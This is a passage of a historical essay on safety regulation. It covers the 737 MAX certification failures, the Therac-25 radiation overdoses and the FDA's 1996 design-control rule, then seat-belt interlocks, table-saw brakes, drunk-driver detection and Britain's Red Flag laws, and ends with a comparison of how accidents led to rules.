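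The institutions that had made aviation safer did not prevent the second crash. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet, if left unmodified, could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only on 13 March 2019, after most other major regulators had.

### Approval by the maker's own staff

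The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the maker's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing staff had approved much of the MAX, including important parts of the MCAS safety assessment. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did this work, 39 percent reported undue pressure. Boeing had also more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

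The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, and the MAX began carrying passengers in the United States again on 29 December. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once for each high-nose event, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training, so it changed the rules for the operator as well as the machine.

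In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also created penalties for managers who interfere with those employees.

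Most of this consists of process duties, but one provision was closer to a design standard. It required airliners approved after December 2022 to have a modern system for sorting and displaying alerts. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. In exchange, it required them to have a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall warnings. Boeing must also add both to existing MAX aircraft.

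Prosecutors charged only one person over the MAX, a former Boeing chief technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing had agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge. The government later revived the case but then settled again, and a federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

The FAA still relies on Boeing's employees. In 2019 it stopped letting them issue the final safety certificate for each finished MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Since 29 September 2025, it has let them issue the certificates again for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks.

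## The Therac-25 and design rules for software in medical devices

About thirty years before software brought down two 737 MAX aircraft, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses. Software is the closest precedent for AI in this history. An inspector cannot measure a program's strength as he could a boiler plate's, and a program that has worked for years can fail when a user types a little faster. In 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, told makers to follow a controlled process when designing them, but it did not specify what safe software had to look like.

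### Two beams and one turntable

The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. As Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the machine treated tumours in two ways. For those near the surface, it fired electrons, which magnets spread over a wide area. For deeper ones, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that converted the electrons to X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy.

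A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the beam would fire at X-ray strength while the turntable was in the wrong position, without the target and filter in place to weaken it.

The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate electrical circuits that kept the beam off if the setup was wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing parts from older models. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

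### Eight seconds at Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. He was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) from the electron beam. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients had X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other values. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

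The operator, an experienced typist, corrected the treatment mode from X-ray to electron in under eight seconds. The software ran several tasks at once. When her cursor first reached the bottom of the screen, one task marked the prescription as complete, set the beam for X-rays and began adjusting the steering magnets. The adjustment took about eight seconds, but the software checked for edits only during the first part of it, so this task missed her correction. Another task read the correction and put the turntable in the electron position. The machine then fired at X-ray strength with no target or filter in the way. Engineers call this kind of error a race condition because the result depends on which task finishes first.

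The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The manual did not explain the code, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the intense beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine had also classed the fault as a minor "pause", so she pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did.

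The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up when the second beam hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He pounded on the door until she opened it. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, about 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, on a spot about a centimetre across.

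Pressing "P" would not seem reckless to someone who didn't know what the message meant. The operator testified that the machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and that her instructors had told her it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. Leveson and Turner give these estimates for the six known accidents:

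| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Skin grafts, scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
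| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's test | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already terminally ill |

Three patients died from the overdoses or their complications. An earlier paper by Leveson gives seven accidents and four deaths, but the 1993 investigation is more detailed.

AECL repeatedly said that an overdose was impossible. Its engineers told the physicist at Marietta that the machine could not have delivered the beam without spreading it. In February 1986, the company wrote to Yakima that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the patient's injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases. According to the Tyler physicist, AECL told him the following month that it knew of no overdoses, although it had investigated the one at Hamilton the previous summer.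 AECL suggested that the clinic might have an electrical problem.

The cause was found because the same operator was at the controls for both Tyler accidents and remembered exactly what she had typed. She and the physicist, Fritz Hager, practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

Radiation clinics had no equivalent of the independent investigators who study air crashes. In *Medical Devices*, Leveson notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so her account relies on lawsuits and government records. Hospitals did not have to report injuries from devices until Congress changed the law in 1990. A year earlier, congressional auditors found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

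### Putting the interlocks back

AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch system and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant to the clinic both wanted a separate device to check the turntable's position. The regulator also wanted dose faults to force a full reset, so that operators could no longer just press "P" to continue. AECL made neither change before the Tyler accidents.

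AECL's first remedy after Tyler was to have clinics remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that AECL's letter to clinics did not mention the defect or the danger. In May 1986, the agency declared the Therac-25 defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

Clinics were still using the machine in January 1987, when a different error caused the second Yakima accident. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command to set up the beam just as the counter returned to zero. If such commands arrived at random, about 0.4 percent (1 in 256) would escape the check, so a clinic could test the machine many times without finding the problem.

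In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL tell clinics to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not find every way the software might fail. The final plan, in July, therefore added protection that did not depend on the software. A new circuit shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, and interlocks checked that the turntable and X-ray equipment were in place. The plan also fixed the known errors, replaced the cryptic messages and made operators re-enter the prescription after any dose fault.

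The separate turntable check that AECL had resisted would probably have prevented the second Yakima accident, in which the turntable was in the wrong place. It might not have prevented the Tyler accidents, because there the turntable matched the treatment on the screen but the beam did not. The new shutdown circuit guarded against both kinds of accident.

The best evidence for hardware interlocks came from a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, whose fuses kept blowing whenever a new class of students began using it. Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that the students' unusual edits were triggering the same software error that had killed two people in Tyler, Texas. The error was only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

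### The design control rule of 1996

The FDA could force AECL to correct a machine after it had hurt people, but the agency had little control over how companies designed new ones. Its 1978 manufacturing rules dealt mainly with whether a factory built each device to its specification, so a factory could follow them and still produce a badly designed device.

Congress gave the FDA power over the design process in 1990. The evidence for this change came from recalls of many products, from patient lifts to pacemakers, so the Therac-25 was at most one influence among several. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), about 44 percent of the quality problems that led to voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 came from design errors that adequate design controls might have prevented. For software,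 design-related errors caused more than 90 percent of failures, usually because the maker had not properly validated the software before production.

FDA's estimates vary. Besides the 44 percent figure, it has given a range of 45 to 50 percent for 1985–89, and it estimated that poor design controls caused 30 percent of recalls in 1988–91. Even 30 percent meant more than 100 recalls a year.

The rule took effect in June 1997, with enforcement of the design controls from June 1998. It covered every device with software and nearly all other devices that posed more than a low risk. Here is how its main steps might have applied to the Therac-25:

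- **Inputs:** The maker writes down what the device must do for users and patients. One requirement could be that the beam never fires unless its strength matches the turntable, even after an edit.
- **Review:** Specialists examine the design at planned stages, along with at least one person not directly responsible for that stage. AECL's lone programmer would have had to explain the software to someone else.
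- **Verification:** The maker checks that the design meets the written requirements, for example by testing edits at different speeds.
- **Validation:** The maker tests production units in real or simulated use, validates the software and analyses the risks. An experienced operator typing at her normal speed might have found the Tyler error.
- **Changes:** The maker reviews and tests each change before introducing it, and records it in the design's history.

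These are process duties. The FDA told companies that its inspectors would examine their procedures and would not use the rule to judge whether a design was safe, though the agency kept other powers to act against unsafe devices. The FDA also concluded that the rule did not prevent injured patients from suing under state law, because it required no particular design.

The FDA's rule made companies responsible for anticipating users' mistakes, even though the agency's own data could have been used to argue for blaming users instead. Among the 1991 incident reports it had finished reviewing, the FDA attributed only 9.3 percent of deaths to device failure. Most of the rest involved user problems or had no clear cause. The agency still expected companies to study how people would use a device and to include user error in their risk analysis.

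The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $81.9 million and prevent 36 to 44 deaths a year, or about $2 million per death, before counting injuries and avoided recalls. Positive train control cost roughly $100 million per death prevented. The FDA's estimate is uncertain because it relies on a panel's judgment that good design controls would have prevented about 73 percent of the 100 recalls it reviewed.

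On 2 February 2026, the FDA replaced most of the rule's text with a reference to ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimated that the change would save $532 million a year. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, so the duty to control the design process remains.

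### Why the FDA did not list safe code

A rule can require a steering column to move no more than five inches in a 30 mph crash, and a column that passes will probably do about as well at 29 mph. Software is much less predictable under conditions that haven't been tested. The Yakima check worked 255 times in a row and failed on the next pass. AECL claimed 2,700 hours of testing and later clarified that it meant 2,700 hours of use, but no number of ordinary treatments would reveal an error that occurred only when an edit was made at a particular moment. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* therefore tells makers to prevent defects during development instead of trying to "test quality into" finished code.

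A design standard for code has a different problem, which is that it must cover devices with little in common. The FDA argued that a method needed for one device might be unnecessary for another. It also expected makers to use current methods, and a fixed list would soon have been out of date. Even identical code can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another, as it was in the Therac-20 and the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner add that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, such as a failure to plan for some situation, rather than from coding errors. A list of approved programming techniques would do little to prevent those accidents.

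Regulators can still write design standards for the machine around the software. A rule could have required every dual-mode accelerator to have a beam shutoff independent of its computer, much as Congress in 1852 allowed for a safety valve beyond the crew's reach. Writing such a rule requires knowing which physical event to prevent. That was easy with a radiation beam but is harder when the software's output is information that a doctor will act on.

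Software also keeps changing after it goes on sale. FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, or 79 percent, the defect came from a change made after the product's release. A regulator that reviewed only the first version would have missed most of these defects. The figure is not evidence that the design controls failed, because most of the period came before those controls took effect.

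### Steam engines and software

Leveson compared software with steam engines in a 1992 paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). She argued that high-pressure engines had spread before anyone understood why boilers exploded. Engineers added safety valves and fusible plugs, but explosions kept increasing. She thought software was following the same path because companies were using it to control dangerous machines before researchers had shown which programming methods made it safe.

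One of her examples is a technique in which separate teams write three or more versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a million (3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003). But if the teams all misunderstand the same difficult case, the versions could fail together as often as once in 1,000 runs. Experiments cast doubt on the assumption that the failures are independent, yet most computerised airliners used the technique.

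Leveson's comparison fits AECL's response to the Hamilton accident well, because the company added a new switch system as a safety device without knowing what had caused the accident. It fits the decision to remove the interlocks less well, because accelerator makers already knew that these machines needed them, and the Therac-20 had them. AECL did not need research like the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments to learn how to prevent the overdoses.

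Software also differs from boilers in ways that affect how to regulate it. Boilers corrode, so a yearly inspection can find one that has become dangerous, but code does not wear out and should instead be inspected again after it changes. Engineers could also learn about all boilers from experiments on a few, because steam and iron behave the same way everywhere. They learn much less about the next program from finding the error in one.

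Leveson advised keeping safety software simple. She praised a Canadian nuclear plant whose shutdown program had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check in detail. The shutdown system planned for Sizewell B in England had 100,000. It also helped to control the reactor, which broke the nuclear industry's rule that control and safety systems should be separate.

She was wary of laws that required particular programming methods, because they might lock in unproven techniques and leave companies feeling that they didn't need to do anything more. She preferred flexible standards and competent engineers, and warned that governments would step in if the profession did not set its own minimum standards. The FDA's 1996 rule was compulsory, though flexible in much the way she wanted.

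## Safety features that were refused, delayed or repealed

Most of the campaigns described so far ended with a compulsory safety feature. Many deaths preceded those laws, but many deaths may also precede campaigns that fail. Four other cases help test whether that is so. Congress banned one safety requirement soon after it took effect, an American agency abandoned another after 22 years, and a third is two years overdue. In Britain, Parliament kept a Victorian precaution until it no longer suited the vehicles it covered.

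### The car that would not start

Few American drivers wore seat belts in the early 1970s. NHTSA wanted passive restraints such as airbags, but from January 1972 it let carmakers fit a warning light and buzzer instead. These ran for at least a minute if someone in the front had not buckled up. Drivers soon learned to silence them by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it.

When passive restraints fell behind schedule, NHTSA required a seat belt interlock on all 1974 models. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) explains that the engine would start only if the driver and any front passenger had each sat down and then latched the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. A belt buckled before the person sat down did not count, so the old trick of leaving it buckled no longer worked.

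Drivers had to buckle up even to idle the engine or move the car a few yards. The seat sensor could also register a bag of groceries as an unbelted passenger. Belts were uncomfortable, and many people who didn't wear them believed they were dangerous in a crash.

NHTSA had tested the seat-belt interlock very little. The one study it paid for beforehand used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no device, about 50 percent in cars with a buzzer, and 56 percent in cars with both a buzzer and the interlock. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own.

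The interlock did better on the road. In 1975, Leon Robertson reported observations from 138 sites, where 59 percent of drivers in 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28 percent in 1973 models with buzzers. If belts reduce the risk of death by 45 percent, that difference would cut deaths among drivers of those cars by about 16 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.45 × 0.59) ÷ (1 − 0.45 × 0.28) ≈ 0.16

The lasting benefit would have been smaller, because more owners disconnected the interlock as time went on.

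Jerry Mashaw, a law professor who co-wrote a history of car safety, says Congress received more letters complaining about the seat-belt interlock than about the Saturday Night Massacre, when President Nixon had the prosecutor investigating him fired. Congress banned the requirement in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, about 14 months after it took effect. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), President Ford noted that more than 56,000 people had died on the roads the year before.

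The ban on seat-belt interlocks, as it stood in the U.S. Code (2009), also covered any buzzer that ran for more than eight seconds. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder.

The law's focus then shifted back to the operator. In 1984, the Transportation Department said it might drop its new passive restraint rule if states covering two-thirds of the population made belts compulsory by April 1989. Carmakers responded by lobbying heavily for laws that would fine unbelted drivers. The states missed the target, so the rule survived, but by 1992 belt laws covered 93 percent of Americans. Belt use reached 75 percent in 2002. It was 80 percent where police could stop a driver just for not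 wearing a belt and 69 percent elsewhere. Punishing operators worked fairly well here, probably because not wearing a belt is usually a choice and police can see it.

### A saw that can detect a finger

The user of a table saw pushes wood by hand into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. Around 2000, Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer trained in physics, invented a way to stop the blade when it touched skin. The blade carries a weak electrical signal, which changes on contact with a person because the body conducts electricity much better than dry wood. A spring-loaded brake then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving only a small cut. The user must then replace the brake and often the blade.

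Table saws injure far more people than most of the machines in this history did. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, gives an estimate of 54,850 blade injuries a year in the United States, including 4,000 amputations (about 11 a day), at a cost of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

In April 2003, Stephen Gass and others from his company, SawStop, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require protection against blade-contact injuries on all table saws. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the agency did not publish its first notice until October 2011. It proposed a rule in May 2017 and a revised version in November 2023.

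The 2017 proposal was a performance standard. When a test probe standing in for a finger moved towards the blade at one metre per second, the saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe. That would give the saw about 3.5 milliseconds after contact to stop the blade or pull it away, less time than a blade spinning 4,000 times a minute takes to make a quarter of a turn.

Makers could meet the standard however they liked, but they feared they would have to buy a licence from SawStop, the company that had asked for the rule. Bosch sold a saw that dropped its blade below the table instead of braking it, but SawStop complained of patent infringement to the US International Trade Commission, which barred imports of the saw in 2017 (*Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof*).

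The patent objection was weaker by 2025. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, some of SawStop's patents had expired, and in February 2024 the company agreed to share one remaining key patent if CPSC adopted the rule. Altendorf and Felder, which make sliding-table saws, had avoided the patents by using other methods, such as cameras that detect a hand near the blade. Even so, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, objected in September 2025 that the rule would make every manufacturer use one company's patented technology.

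SawStop might have done better to offer its patent waiver sooner. It made the offer almost 21 years after its petition, whereas the owners of Janney's coupler patent waived part of their rights five years before Congress required automatic couplers. But an early waiver would have cost SawStop much of its reward for the invention.

Toolmakers also objected to the price, especially for cheap saws. If Americans own 20 million table saws, which is probably an overestimate, injuries costing $4 billion a year come to $200 per saw annually. A device costing several hundred dollars could then pay for itself within a few years if it prevented most injuries. But $200 is an average, and a cabinetmaker who saws all day runs a much higher risk than someone who builds a shelf twice a year. Both would have to pay for the device.

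Lawsuits did not settle the matter either. In 2010, a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a floor installer who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without this protection, and an appeals court upheld the award. In a similar case, an Illinois jury found for Ryobi, but an appeals court later ordered a new trial. With results this uncertain, a maker could reasonably decide that paying an occasional award was cheaper than redesigning its saws.

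CPSC dropped the proposal in *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, published on 29 September 2025. The agency's chairman had said that rules imposing unnecessary costs, restricting choice or reducing competition were no longer priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”*. The agency would now have to issue a new proposal before it could require the device.

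### Cars that detect drunk drivers

In 2019, a drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky motorway killed the Abbases, a Michigan family. Their congresswoman, Debbie Dingell, pushed for technology that would stop drunk people from driving, and Congress ordered it in the infrastructure law of November 2021, as Burke recounts in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) reports that crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30 percent of all road deaths.

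The law told NHTSA to write a standard requiring new passenger vehicles to detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The system could monitor the driver's performance, measure the driver's blood alcohol, or do both, but it had to work accurately and without any action by the driver. Drivers convicted of drunk driving often have to blow into a tester before their car will start, and NHTSA considers those devices effective. But most sober people would probably object to doing this before every trip.

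NHTSA had to issue the final rule by 15 November 2024, though the law allows up to three more years if a standard cannot yet meet the legal requirements. In September 2025, the mandate's sponsors complained that the deadline had passed without action (Dingell and Lujan, *Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*). In February 2026, NHTSA told Congress it was committed to the rule but gave no date for it.

NHTSA found nothing on the market that could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively, whereas some railways were already using automatic couplers and positive train control when Congress required them. The agency has worked with carmakers on breath and touch sensors since 2008. It has built a prototype that simulates a drunk person's breath for testing these sensors, but no production car has one to test. Most of the driver-monitoring cameras already in use are designed to detect drowsiness,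 inattention or sudden illness.

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a drunk-driving detection system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. Based on its figures, the total could be even higher. If the system wrongly stopped one in every 1,000 sober trips, it would make about 227 million false stops a year. Official estimates put drunk trips at about 127 million in 2020. If the system caught nearly all of those, almost two-thirds of its stops would involve sober drivers (227 ÷ 354 ≈ 0.64).

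That calculation assumes every sober driver is equally likely to set off the system. An alcohol sensor should be much less likely to misjudge someone who has drunk nothing than someone just under the limit. A system that acted only well above the limit could avoid many false stops, but it would miss more drunk drivers. Even a rare false stop could be serious, for example if someone was driving to hospital. If the car detects alcohol only after it is moving, stopping in a traffic lane may be more dangerous than carrying on.

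Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky tried to block funding for it. The House rejected his attempt by 268 votes to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in voting against him, and that another Republican, Keith Self, accused them of ensuring that "the government can shut off your car whenever it wants".

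The law calls for a system in the car that responds to the driver's condition, not a switch that officials can use from a distance. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both reject the "kill switch" rumour. But a sensor that checks for alcohol collects sensitive information, and a hacker might be able to interfere with a system that can stop a car. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must resolve before it can propose a rule.

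Two congressmen drafted amendments to repeal the mandate in the spring of 2026 (Roy, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison, *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*). According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), NHTSA had still not proposed a rule by late October. Insurers may act first, as their highway safety institute plans to include features that address risky behaviour, such as drunk driving, in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. That would give carmakers a reason to develop the technology even without a federal standard.

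### The man with the red flag

In Britain in the 1860s, self-propelled road vehicles were often steam engines weighing as much as 14 tons. They could block narrow roads or make horses bolt, and some had already been involved in fatal accidents. According to Solicitors Journal, the judge Lord Esher later observed that Parliament had treated them as "dangerous machines, likely to cause mischief on highways".

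The Locomotive Act 1861 set speed limits of 10 mph on the open road and 5 mph in towns. The Locomotive Act 1865 cut these to 4 and 2 mph and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. At 4 mph, an engine takes about half a minute to cover 60 yards, long enough for a rider to calm a horse or turn off the road. The rules made journeys slower and more expensive, but they addressed a real danger. They also suited the owners of railways and horse-drawn coaches, who had lobbied hard for the act, according to The Independent (2015).

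In 1878, Parliament stopped requiring the person who walked ahead of a locomotive to carry a flag and let them stay only 20 yards ahead, but it kept the speed limits. By the 1890s, these limits also applied to petrol cars that weighed about a ton. IET's *the not quite so fast and the furious* recounts how Walter Arnold was caught driving one at 8 mph, about the pace of a trotting horse, where the limit was 2 mph. In 1896, Parliament exempted vehicles under 3 tons from the old rules and gave them a limit of 14 mph (*Locomotive Acts*). Heavy engines were not exempted, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still listed their limits as 4 and 2 mph.

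The 1865 Act could have held back British petrol cars for only about ten years, because Karl Benz did not build his first in Germany until 1885. Many commentators blame the act for Britain's late start in making cars, and The Independent quotes one writer's view that it "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport" for more than a quarter of a century, which is a stronger claim than the dates support. The act did not end the steam coach services that carried passengers around London at 15 to 20 mph in 1834, since these had died out well before 1865. It probably did discourage work on light steam vehicles before 1885, since few people would invest in a fast carriage that could legally go no faster than a pedestrian.

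Under the 1865 Act, an inventor who built a quieter vehicle with better brakes still had to send someone ahead on foot. A limit on noise or stopping distance would have stayed useful for longer as vehicles improved.

### Obstacles that other features avoided

Drivers dealt with the interlock on every trip, and the owners of road engines had to pay someone to walk ahead. Collapsible steering columns and yearly boiler tests were much less intrusive. A visible burden is a political problem because the people who bear it know who they are and can write to Congress, while nobody can tell in advance which drivers a seat belt will save.

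A safety device feels more burdensome when it acts against people who have done nothing wrong, as steamboat engineers complained the Evans safety guard did. The rarer the dangerous mistake, the more accurate a device has to be to avoid this. A drunk-driving detector would test drivers on well over a thousand sober trips for every drunk one. Accuracy is easier to achieve with an automatic train brake because it responds to a broken pipe, which is almost always a reason to stop.

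Both problems were smaller for table saws, because the device rarely interferes with ordinary work and contact with skin is a fairly clear signal. The rule still failed, partly because one company controlled the best-known way to comply, which gave competitors a reason to oppose the rule even if they accepted that the device worked.

A ban can become outdated, just as a requirement can. Congress outlawed the seat-belt interlock when belts were uncomfortable and seat sensors were crude. Both later improved, but the ban on long buzzers lasted until 2012. Carmakers may now use an interlock to meet a safety standard, but 49 U.S.C. § 30124 still bars NHTSA from requiring one.

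## What the cases show about accident scale, operator error and insurers

Nine of the safety features described so far became compulsory and stayed that way. Two sets of software failures led mainly to process duties, Congress banned one feature, and two others still have no rule. The years in the table run from the first good evidence or official proposal of a remedy to the law that required it.

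| Case | Toll | Blame of operators | Insurers | Tested fix, and years until required | Kind of rule | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US, 1852 | Repeated disasters, about 3,270 deaths by 1848 | Strong | No leading part | Pressure test, locked valve; 35 | Performance and design | About 65% fewer explosions per mile |
| Factory boilers, Massachusetts, 1908 | Steady loss, then 58 deaths at Brockton | Mixed | Strong | Hartford Standards; 20 | Design | No clean estimate |
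| Train brakes, UK, 1889 | One disaster, about 80 deaths | Strong | None apparent | Automatic brake; 12 | Performance | No estimate |
| Couplers and power brakes, US, 1893 | Steady loss, about 300 coupling deaths a year | Strong | None apparent | Janney coupler; 20 | Mostly performance | Coupling death rate down 55% in 12 years, partly from the law |
| Positive train control, US, 2008 | One disaster, 25 deaths | Strong | None apparent | Partly ready; 18 | Performance | No estimate |
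| Factory guards, US, from 1877 | Steady loss | Strong | Important after 1910 | Guards; unclear | Design, for owners | Steel injury rate down 73% by 1937–39, from several causes |
| Cars, US, 1966 | Steady loss, 49,000 deaths in 1965 | Strong | Late | Safer prototype; 5 | Performance | About 328,000 lives by 2002, including voluntary features |
| Cockpit knobs, US, by 1964 | Steady loss, uncounted | Strong | None apparent | Shaped knobs; up to 17 | Design | No reliable count |
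| Ground proximity warning, US, 1974 | One disaster, 92 deaths, after others | Strong | None apparent | Warning computer; under 5 | Design | Fewer crashes, size unclear |
| Medical device software, US, 1996 | Recalls; six known Therac-25 overdoses | Mixed | None apparent | Interlocks, which the rule did not require | Process duty | Forecast only |
| 737 MAX, US, 2020 | Two disasters, 346 deaths | Strong at first | None apparent | Comparing two sensors; about 2 | Mostly process duties | No estimate |
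| Seat-belt interlock, US, 1973–74 | Steady loss, about 56,000 deaths a year | Strong | None apparent | Barely tested | Design, then banned | Belt use 59%, against 28% |
| Table saws, US, dropped 2025 | Steady loss, about 54,850 injuries a year | Unclear | None apparent | Blade brake; no rule after 25 | Performance, proposed | None |
| Drunk-driver detection, US, ordered 2021 | Steady loss, 12,429 deaths in 2023 | Strong | Plan to reward it | None yet | Performance, overdue | None |

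People blamed operators in nearly every case, including those that ended without a rule, so blame alone cannot explain why some industries changed.

### Shocking accidents and accumulated deaths

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how fast lawmakers acted. Parliament passed its brake law eleven weeks after the Armagh rail crash. American roads killed about 134 people on an average day in 1965, more than died at Armagh, but Congress acted only after decades of tens of thousands of road deaths a year.

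The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that "the cold calculation of total losses" moved legislators less than single disasters "at one's doorstep". The steamboat figures support him. Boiler explosions killed travellers at very roughly the same rate as cars did for most of the twentieth century. Stagecoaches were probably more dangerous than steamboats, but a stagecoach accident could not kill 80 people at a city landing, as a boiler explosion could.

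People get used to steady losses. According to Munich Re, factory owners in the 1850s assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two. In 2024, when newspapers were full of minor incidents on airliners, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy pointed out that 118 people would die on American roads that day and asked, "Where is the outrage?" (AirlineGeeks, *NTSB Chair Calls Out Sensationalized Aviation Headlines*, 2024).

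Coal mining shows that the hazard that gets attention may not be the main danger. Aldrich writes that explosions were the only hazard in underground mines that clearly declined between the wars. Yet six explosions in 1940, which killed 276 people, finally led to federal mine inspection the next year.

Political scientists call such disasters focusing events, because they suddenly draw the attention of the public and politicians to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its less visible damage and an already polarised debate.

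In a deadlock of that kind, somebody has already drafted the law. By 1937, for example, American politicians had settled most of their arguments about replacing the 1906 drug act, but the bill was stuck. Then more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, and Congress passed the new act in 1938, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). The Senate had passed a steamboat bill before the *Moselle* exploded, and the Board of Trade had published its conditions for brakes twelve years before Armagh. In these cases the disaster determined when the law passed, and people who had worked on the problem for years supplied most of its contents. When the *Helen McGregor* exploded in 1830, nobody yet understood boilers well enough to write good rules, so that disaster led to research instead.

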